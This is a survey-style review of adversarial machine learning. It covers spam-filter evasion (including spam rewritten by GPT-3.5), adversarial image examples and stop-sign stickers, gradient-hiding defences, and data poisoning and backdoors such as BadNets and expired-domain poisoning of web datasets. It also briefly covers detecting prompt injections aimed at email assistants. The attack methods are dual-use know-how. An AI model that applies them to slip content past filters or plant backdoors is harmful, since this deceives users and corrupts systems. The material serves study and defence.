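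Filters could still use evidence such as the headers and the presence of an image, and researchers soon began analysing the images themselves. *Effectiveness and Limitations of Statistical Spam Filters* (2009), a review, cites a method that Aradhye, Myers and Herson published in 2005 for recognising spam by analysing its images. Other filters used optical character recognition to extract the text from an image, then scored the words as usual. Spammers responded by adding specks and lines, tilting the letters or varying the colours, much as websites did at the time in the distorted-letter puzzles that kept out automated visitors. They also made small random changes to each copy so that filters could not catch it by checking a list of known images.

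### Rewriting the whole message

Spammers who kept to text could also replace their suspicious words. In 2007, *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, proposed doing this automatically with synonyms. Graham had already considered a more thorough rewriting of spam in less spammy language in *So Far, So Good*, an early essay on Bayesian filters. He thought this was the only trick on his list likely to succeed, but that it would take a lot of work. A mortgage spammer would have to avoid "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage", to which Graham's filter gave spam probabilities between 96% and 99.95%, and find euphemisms that other mortgage spammers had not already used.

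Language models have removed most of that work. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to make spam less aggressive and replace spam-like wording, at a cost of 0.17 cents per email. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, let through 73.7% of the rewritten messages when they had minimal headers. Replacing individual words from a list of more than 750 got at most 0.4% of messages through. The synonym attack of 2004 worked better because Dalvi's imaginary spammer knew the weight of every word.

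The 73.7% should be read with the same caution as Wittel and Wu's result, for the same reason. With the original headers in place, only 9.4% of the rewritten messages got through. Without them, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting, so the 73.7% comes from just 137 messages. The spam was also almost 20 years old. SpamAssassin combines a Bayesian classifier with hand-written rules, and Josten and Weis ran it on default settings and described no training, so the test may be weak evidence about a filter that has learned from its users' mail. Model refusals were another obstacle, with GPT-3.5 refusing about a fifth of the requests and the newer GPT-4o refusing nearly 95%.

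### Filters built on language models

Many current filters use neural networks, which can take account of word order and context, so in principle they should be harder to fool with a list of unrelated words. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested this on BERT and GPT-2, two older and fairly small language models that they had trained further to recognise spam. They looked for good words using a simpler classifier and then tried them on the language models, so the attack relied on transfer. For one set of emails, from the energy company Enron, they found 11 words, including "kaminski" and "enrononline". These are names from the company's own correspondence. Graham had said this kind of word would work best, but an outsider would struggle to guess them.

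When Tang and Li put the good words at the start of the Enron spam, every message got through. When they put the words after the first sentence, 27% to 38% of the messages got through, or 38% to 53% if the words had been worked into a sentence. Words at the end of the message made little difference. Tang and Li suggest that what a language model reads first affects how it interprets the rest. A simpler explanation may be that they had set the filters to read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Good words at the start would push most of the advertisement past that limit, and good words at the end would often fall past it themselves. The 100% success rate may therefore be due more to this setting than to how language models read.

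Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, compared six neural filters on three collections of email. They chose which words to attack by using one of the filters to score how strongly each word indicated spam. On the Enron emails, replacing the chosen words with a marker for an unknown word cut that filter's accuracy from 98.6% to 55.4%. Under the same attack, the accuracy of a filter using a different type of network fell only from 98.9% to 88.8%. Almost all the extra errors were spam getting through. But a message without its most important words is of little use to a spammer. Replacing words with synonyms, which preserves the meaning, left the accuracy of both filters above 96%.

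Hotoğlu and colleagues also describe a defence by Jorgensen and colleagues against the use of good words. It divides each email into segments and trains the filter on the collection of segments, so that innocent text in one part does not simply cancel out an advertisement in another.

Careless changes still achieve little, as in 2004. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then altered spam by writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding spaces and ending messages with a phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the spam they tried got through. They tested only a few messages and deliberately did not search for changes that would work, so this is evidence only about spammers who make careless changes.

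Larger models seem to withstand altered spam better, though not reliably. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested GPT-4, DeepSeek, Llama 2 and Mixtral on text messages. The attacks changed single characters in spam words, inserted invisible characters, or swapped letters for others that look identical. Most of the models withstood these changes, and further training on spam made the models more robust. Training also helped when messages were unaltered. GPT-4, given only a description of the task, missed 14% of spam, while a version of Mixtral trained on labelled messages missed under 2% and wrongly blocked under 1% of legitimate ones. Mixtral trained on old spam also lost much less accuracy on recent spam than older kinds of filter did.

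None of these recent experiments attacked a large email provider's complete filter. Google says Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Providers can also use evidence that a spammer cannot change by editing text, such as the sender's history. Smaller commercial products have done worse. According to Salman and Basta, earlier tests of filtering apps for mobile phones and third-party anti-spam services found all of them vulnerable to altered messages.

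Some filters now also have to catch emails that carry prompt injections aimed at the user's AI assistant. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built one whose main text detector adds up weights for words and pairs of words, much like the maximum entropy filter of 2005. The detector had to predict which emails entered in a public contest would get past an assistant's defences. On a random sample of the data it scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines the share of successful entries it found with the share of its alarms that were right. When Hashmi and colleagues trained it on the first phase of the contest and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.46, although about half of the entries succeeded in each phase.

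## Small changes that fool image classifiers

People fooled biometric systems before anyone had published research on evading learned spam filters. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2002 Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingerprints from plastic-like materials and used them to fool identity checks. A fake fingerprint works because it closely resembles a real one. About ten years later, researchers found that they could also fool a classifier with a picture that people still recognised correctly.

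The spam filters of 2004 and 2005 were linear classifiers, which add up one weight per feature. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of good words. By about 2010, more and more people thought this made nonlinear classifiers safer.

A test published in 2013 seemed to confirm it. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded 50% of the time against a linear version of the detector, but for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear version. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the important features lay behind a transformation that was "mathematically hard to invert". Biggio and Roli point out the simpler reason that the attack suited linear classifiers and was not sophisticated enough for nonlinear ones.

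### Following the gradient

Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, showed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that an attacker does not need to invert the transformation. They considered classifiers that compute a score g(x) and call the input x malicious if the score is zero or more. The gradient of g is a list of slopes, one per feature, which shows how much the score would change if that feature rose slightly. The slopes of a linear classifier are its weights, so they are the same for every input. They vary between inputs in a nonlinear classifier, but anyone who knows the model can usually calculate them.

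The attacker looks for the input with the lowest score within a fixed distance of the original, x⁰:

x* = argmin g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Starting from x⁰, the attacker calculates the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step goes beyond the distance limit, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats this until the score stops falling, even after the classifier has changed its answer, because if an input only just gets through, the operator could block it by adjusting the threshold slightly.

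Biggio and colleagues tested an attack on malware detectors using 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in each file's internal structure, such as "/Comment". Adding parts to a PDF is easy, but removing them can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts. One detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. With the threshold set to block 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past it. A nonlinear SVM was harder to evade, but it also failed as the number of added keywords grew.

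Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. The gradient of their scores was close to zero for many malicious files, so the search stopped soon after it started. Biggio and colleagues solved this by adding a term that pulled each file towards the features of known harmless files, which made evasion much more likely. An attacker who could not see inside the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on only 100 files labelled by the real detector, then attacking the substitute.

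Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their original result was partly right, since the nonlinear SVM took more changes to evade than the linear one. But they had been wrong to conclude from one failed attack that the classifier was robust.

The 2013 paper also contains an early adversarial example made from an image. The attack altered a handwritten 3 until an SVM trained to distinguish 3s from 7s classified it as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. This SVM was linear, though Biggio described it as nonlinear in an October 2025 talk.

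### Every picture an ostrich

Another group found the same effect without thinking about attackers. They studied deep neural networks, which pass an image's pixels through many layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what such networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network label it differently. They expected obvious changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible.

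Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which they posted in December 2013 and presented at a conference in 2014, named these pictures adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still between 0 (black) and 1 (white)

Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label. In their best-known example, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition competition in 2012, labelled each one an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

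The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still got the right label.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer by training networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Images altered to fool the first network caused 5.9% errors in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size, so the smallest successful changes transferred poorly. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7% errors. This fits Biggio's reason for going beyond the threshold. A minimal change barely fools the model it was made for, so it can fail on another model with a slightly different boundary.

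### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, even though they are close to almost every ordinary image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers.

Suppose a linear score has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average size of 0.1. The attacker may change each input by no more than ε = 0.01. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. Each change shifts the score by only 0.001 on average, but they all push it the same way, so the total shift is

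ε × average weight × number of inputs = 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.1, random changes would typically shift the score by about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. With 100,000 inputs and the same average weight, the attacker could shift the score by 100.

The fast gradient sign method applies this plan to a neural network:

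x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the network's loss for the correct label, and ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attack takes one gradient calculation, using the same procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training.

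In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 caused a neural network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of this size, a quarter of the full brightness range, is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. A much smaller ε of 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, a larger network, labelled a photograph. That is roughly the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

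The linear explanation accounts for why such a crude method works and why simple linear classifiers also have adversarial examples. It also gives some support to the earlier belief about nonlinear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that strongly nonlinear models called RBF networks were less vulnerable, much as the nonlinear SVM had been on PDF files. However, designers make most networks behave almost linearly to make them easier to train.

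### More steps, or less knowledge

A slope describes a curved surface accurately only near the point where it was measured, so an attack that takes one large step can fail. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio took many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change to each pixel within ε. Madry and colleagues later improved the attack by adding random noise to the image before the first step. Researchers usually call this method projected gradient descent. Biggio and colleagues had used essentially the same procedure in 2013, and Biggio and Roli regard the later method as an independent rediscovery.

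These attacks require access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that images that fool the substitute may also fool the target. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) notes that this takes very few queries to the target if the attacker knows the task and has similar data. Papernot and colleagues (2017) used more queries, improving the substitute with the target's answers to carefully chosen images.

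An attacker can also work using only the system's answers. If the system reports how confident it is, the attacker can try small changes and keep those that lower its confidence in the right label. If the system gives only a label, the attacker can start with a picture that already gets the wrong label and gradually make it more like the original, checking that the label stays wrong. Lowd and Meek's search for good words in 2005 also relied on finding the point where the spam filter changed its answer.

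### Turtles and stop signs

An attacker outside the laboratory often cannot edit the pixels a classifier receives. A camera takes the picture, and the angle, distance and lighting vary. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone held almost straight on. Other researchers soon found that small changes in viewpoint often stopped such images from working.

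Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this variation by including it in the search. At each step, their method applied a random sample of transformations to the image, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and followed the average gradient, so that the result would fool the classifier from most viewpoints. For solid objects, the method simulated how the object would look from different positions and changed only the colours on its surface.

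Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surfaces designed to make Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, label them "rifle" and "espresso". They chose both wrong labels at random and had full access to the classifier. They then photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the pictures, gave another wrong label in 16% and labelled it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier had correctly labelled ordinary prints of both objects every time. The researchers also found that making an object fool the classifier from more viewpoints generally required making the changes to its surface more visible.

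In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered real stop signs with black and white stickers. They designed the stickers using photographs of signs at various distances and angles, along with artificial changes in brightness and position. Their calculation confined the changes to patches that resembled graffiti or abstract art and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

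The researchers tested the signs on two road-sign classifiers they had trained themselves. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour and used every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier labelled a sign as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

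| Stop sign | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art stickers | Trained on US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract art stickers | Trained mainly on German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | Trained on US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Full poster of a subtly altered sign | Trained on US signs | 100% | 100% |

The tests made the attackers' task easier because Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. A self-driving car has to find the sign in the whole scene. Programs that both find and classify objects are called detectors. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the stop-sign experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both found the altered signs about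 as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. A detector never frames a sign in exactly the same way twice, so the pattern keeps moving relative to the frame. The two classifiers had also worked from images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which left an attacker few pixels to change. Eykholt and colleagues then tried looser, partly random cropping. The first classifier still gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on average, and some wrong label 90% of the time. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their method could fool YOLO. Lu and colleagues had said only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that it was impossible.

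Altering signs one by one is slow. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a sticker with small dots on the camera instead, which leaves the objects in view untouched. But the attacker needs access to the camera.

A more basic objection is that nobody needs machine learning to stop a car from detecting a sign. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs already get knocked over, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

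Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using only unnoticeable changes, and found none. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing get past automatic copyright checks by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, which their viewers don't mind. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines would do better to use a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs than to alter it subtly, since a person may review the picture. Image spammers also made obvious changes.

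This is a strong argument against requiring changes to be invisible, but a weaker one against Eykholt's stickers, which were meant to be seen and to look like vandalism. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable change may benefit an attacker, because it can work longer before anyone discovers it and is easier to deny. A city will replace a flattened sign, but might leave one with a few stickers. Gilmer and colleagues still thought the stickers took a lot of effort and expertise for what they achieved.

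### Training on adversarial examples

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had tried an early version, but their method of finding the examples was slow, and the fast gradient sign method made the defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight in training to ordinary images and newly altered ones. Their network's error rate on images altered by the fast method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary images of digits. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, because random noise seldom changes an image in a direction that misleads the network.

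This network had learned to resist a one-step attack, and it was still very confident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4%. Madry and colleagues trained against the stronger, many-step attack. They chose the parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the limit ε, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Both parts repeat throughout training, so it takes much more computation than ordinary training.

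Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model that has learned to resist a small change to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change a lot. Many such defences make the model misclassify more ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues noted that these extra mistakes help attackers who use the simplest method, which is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong.

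### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. One early proposal, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the first network's outputs so that the gradients attackers use become very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed stronger attacks and found that distillation gave only limited protection. Papernot and colleagues, who had proposed the defence, also got past it. They attacked a substitute model whose outputs changed more smoothly, then used the same altered images to fool the distilled network.

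The same problem was widespread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued, without mathematical proof, that their defences resisted white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which left the attacker's gradient missing, wrong or useless but did not eliminate adversarial examples. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

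Some defences hid the gradient by adding a step with no useful slope. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the image through the real defence to get the network's answer, but calculated the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the encoding. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

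Other defences changed the image or the network at random each time, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over many random runs, as Athalye had already done for the turtle. A few defences put the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Attackers restored a usable gradient by substituting a simpler calculation or describing the image in a different way.

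| Defence | Accuracy under its designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which makes an image more typical before classifying it | 46% | 9% |

The rows involve different collections of images, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The designers of the random resizing method had dismissed an attack on a larger number of random patterns as computationally impossible, but averaging over random samples made it feasible.

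The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. Madry's version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly and almost none under this attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had appeared to help, but it reduced accuracy to 30% because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training.

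### Testing a defence properly

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone proposing a defence must test it with an adaptive attack, limited only by the stated threat model. If they then change the defence, they also need to design a new attack. The attacker has the easier job, because one successful method disproves a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no method works.

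They also listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack works better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the attack's success.

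Each of these signs suggests that the search failed, since a competent attacker should do at least as well with more information or more freedom. Researchers then began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned against this, especially for defences that add random noise, because the list does not cover every way to hide a gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already written that the signs might not identify every case.

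Mistakes in the attacks are another cause of false confidence. In the October 2025 talk, Biggio described work from 2022 that found errors in the versions of projected gradient descent in widely used software libraries. A later project, AttackBench, tested more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks to find out which were reliable. An unsuccessful attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a better attack may still succeed. Some researchers avoid this problem by proving mathematically that no change within a given limit will alter the model's answer, but Biggio said this was feasible only in simple cases.

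Researchers have improved on Madry's 2018 result of 47%, but Biggio's verdict in 2025 was "still small progress after 20+ years", which he attributed to the difficulty of testing defences reliably. He thought that securing a model alone could still help where inputs have few features and attackers have little freedom to change them. Goodfellow's arithmetic supports this, because an attacker with fewer features to change has fewer small changes to add up.

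## Poisoning the data a system learns from

In evasion, the attacker has to alter every input. A poisoned model makes mistakes even on inputs the attacker has never touched.

### How bad examples move a decision

The effect is easiest to see in a naive Bayes spam filter, which gets its weights by counting. Suppose a company trains one on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "invoice" occurs in 100 of the legitimate messages and 10 of the spam messages, so its weight is log(0.002 / 0.02), or about −2.3. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing the word. After retraining, "invoice" occurs in 110 of 5,100 spam messages, and its weight rises to about +0.08. The word now counts slightly against real invoices instead of helping them reach the inbox, although the attacker supplied only 1% of the training data.

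Most other models learn by minimising their total error on the training examples rather than by counting words, and each poisoned example adds to that total. The training algorithm may reduce the total by moving the boundary between categories, even if some real examples end up on the wrong side.

Some attackers want the system to make so many mistakes that people stop using it. Others want one chosen error, such as the loss of a particular email, and prefer the system to work normally otherwise so that nobody investigates. An attacker who plants a backdoor also lets the system work normally on ordinary inputs, but can cause the error at any time by including the backdoor's trigger in an input.

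### Spam that retrains the filter

In 2004, as Graham-Cumming recounts, Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried to make a spam filter block legitimate mail by adding common English words to the spam they used to train and test it. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The researchers suggested that filters ignore common words or treat them as neutral.

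In 2006, Graham-Cumming tried to make spam look less like spam to a filter. Some filters score each word by the share of spam messages that contain it. A word that occurs in 500 of 1,000 spam messages scores 50%, and another 1,000 spam messages without the word reduce its score to 25%. Graham-Cumming sent a filter messages that each contained a single random string, such as "HLAHEJGE", under headers copied from real spam. The filter recognised them as spam and automatically retrained on them, which lowered the score of every real spam word.

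The attack worked, but very inefficiently. Graham-Cumming's test mail included 3,417 real spam messages, and he added 100 one-word messages for each of them, or 341,700 in total. The share of spam that the filter caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. This got 101 spam messages through, or one for about every 3,400 one-word messages. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. An operator could defeat the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records or by not letting it retrain on its own decisions. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

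In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that poisoning could do much more damage when the attacker targeted legitimate mail. They attacked SpamBayes, the filter Wittel and Wu had tested, and assumed that an organisation regularly retrained it on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack message as spam.

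In Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack, the attacker fills spam with as many different words as possible. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word never weakens the effect of the others. An attacker who knows only what language the victims use therefore does best to include as much of that language as will fit. The researchers tried a dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet. The Usenet list did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail. When 101 of these messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter labelled 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure", enough that most users would have been better off without the filter.

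The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, it would still have contained about three times as many. An operator who checked message sizes could probably have spotted the attack messages.

In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages, each time sending 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. Partial guesses were enough because the spam scores of the guessed words rose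 sharply, while those of the other words fell only slightly.

Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. One measures the effect of each new message by training a small filter with and without it, then comparing the mistakes on 50 other messages. A dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A cut-off between these numbers flagged every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. But this defence could not detect the focused attack, which does its harm only when the target message arrives.

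The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds after retraining, because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. With this defence, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure". Nelson and colleagues described both defences as successful, but this one was only partly so, because users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

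### Finding the most harmful example

The best dictionary attack is easy to work out because SpamBayes scores words separately. In a support vector machine, a single training example can shift the whole boundary, and its effect depends on all the other examples. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, described the search for the most harmful example as one optimisation inside another. In simplified form, the attacker chooses an example x_c, with a fixed label y_c, to solve

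max over x_c of Σ ℓ(f*(x), y), summed over held-out examples,

where f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summed over the training data, + ℓ(f(x_c), y_c) ]

In the first line, the attacker tries to make the trained model as inaccurate as possible on new examples. The second line is the victim's ordinary training, with the poisoned example included. Poisoning is harder than evasion because every change to x_c produces a different model. Biggio and his co-authors worked out how the trained model shifts when x_c moves slightly, and used this to compute a gradient for adjusting x_c.

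They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with a training set of 100 images. The attack started with a copy of a 7 labelled "1" and altered the image a little at a time. This produced a blurred figure, with the lower part of the 7 straightened to look more like a 1. In their example runs, adding one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image without these alterations raised it much less.

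This was close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the exact training data. Biggio and colleagues called that generally unrealistic, although an attacker might manage with similar data. Results also varied widely between runs. One image was again roughly 1% of the training data, which had about 100 images, and it would matter far less among millions.

### Backdoors that pass inspection

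A developer can discover a large loss of accuracy by testing the model on held-out data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attack that this test doesn't detect. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a neural network. The company adds copies of some training images, each with a small mark and a wrong label. The network learns the ordinary task from the clean images and learns from the altered copies to give the wrong answer when an image contains the mark. The customer's test images don't contain the mark, so testing on them doesn't reveal the attack.

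In a test on handwritten digits, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the corner. Gu and his co-authors trained one network to read each marked digit as the next one up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Its error rate on unmarked digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the attack.

They then trained networks to find and classify US road signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to mistake a stop sign with a trigger on it for a speed limit sign.

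| Trigger | Accuracy on unmarked signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their network, a Faster R-CNN detector, labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Eykholt's stickers had failed to fool this type of detector in Lu's tests. Gu and colleagues could use any mark because they trained the network to respond to it, whereas Eykholt had to find a pattern that would mislead a network trained on clean data.

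The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new network classified 74.9% of unmarked signs correctly, but only 61.6% of marked ones. An attacker could widen the gap by strengthening the parts of the original network that responded to the trigger, but this also reduced accuracy on unmarked signs.

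This attacker controlled the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the digit attack work. They reported that it worked when marked images made up "only 10%" of the digit training set, far more than an outsider could add unnoticed to a large dataset.

### Getting poison into a public dataset

Most early research assumed that attackers could put examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how attackers might do this and what it would cost. They checked ten public datasets, most of which paired the web addresses of pictures with captions, to see how many of the pictures were on expired domains that an attacker could buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions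 of pictures.

New datasets were also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of the domains hosting its pictures expired in the meantime. On the day of its release, domains hosting 0.1% of the pictures were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total. Carlini and his co-authors bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests sent to them, without supplying any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

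To test whether so few pictures could do harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so the researchers replaced pictures whose captions already suited the attack. They then trained a model on this copy to match pictures with text. In 60% of their attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture as the category they wanted. In a similar test, they got a safety filter to flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

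Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic copies of the site, and a malicious edit made just before a copy is taken will stay in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. They made no edits themselves.

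The defence against replaced pictures is to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each one. Software can then discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but it also discards harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals exactly. Wikipedia could hold back each copy of its content for a day while trusted editors remove vandalism.

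Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that an attacker can corrupt one concept in an image generator by outweighing only the training pictures of that concept and closely related ones. Image generators had seemed fairly safe from poisoning because they train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but most concepts appear in only a small share of them. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, the researchers found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions.

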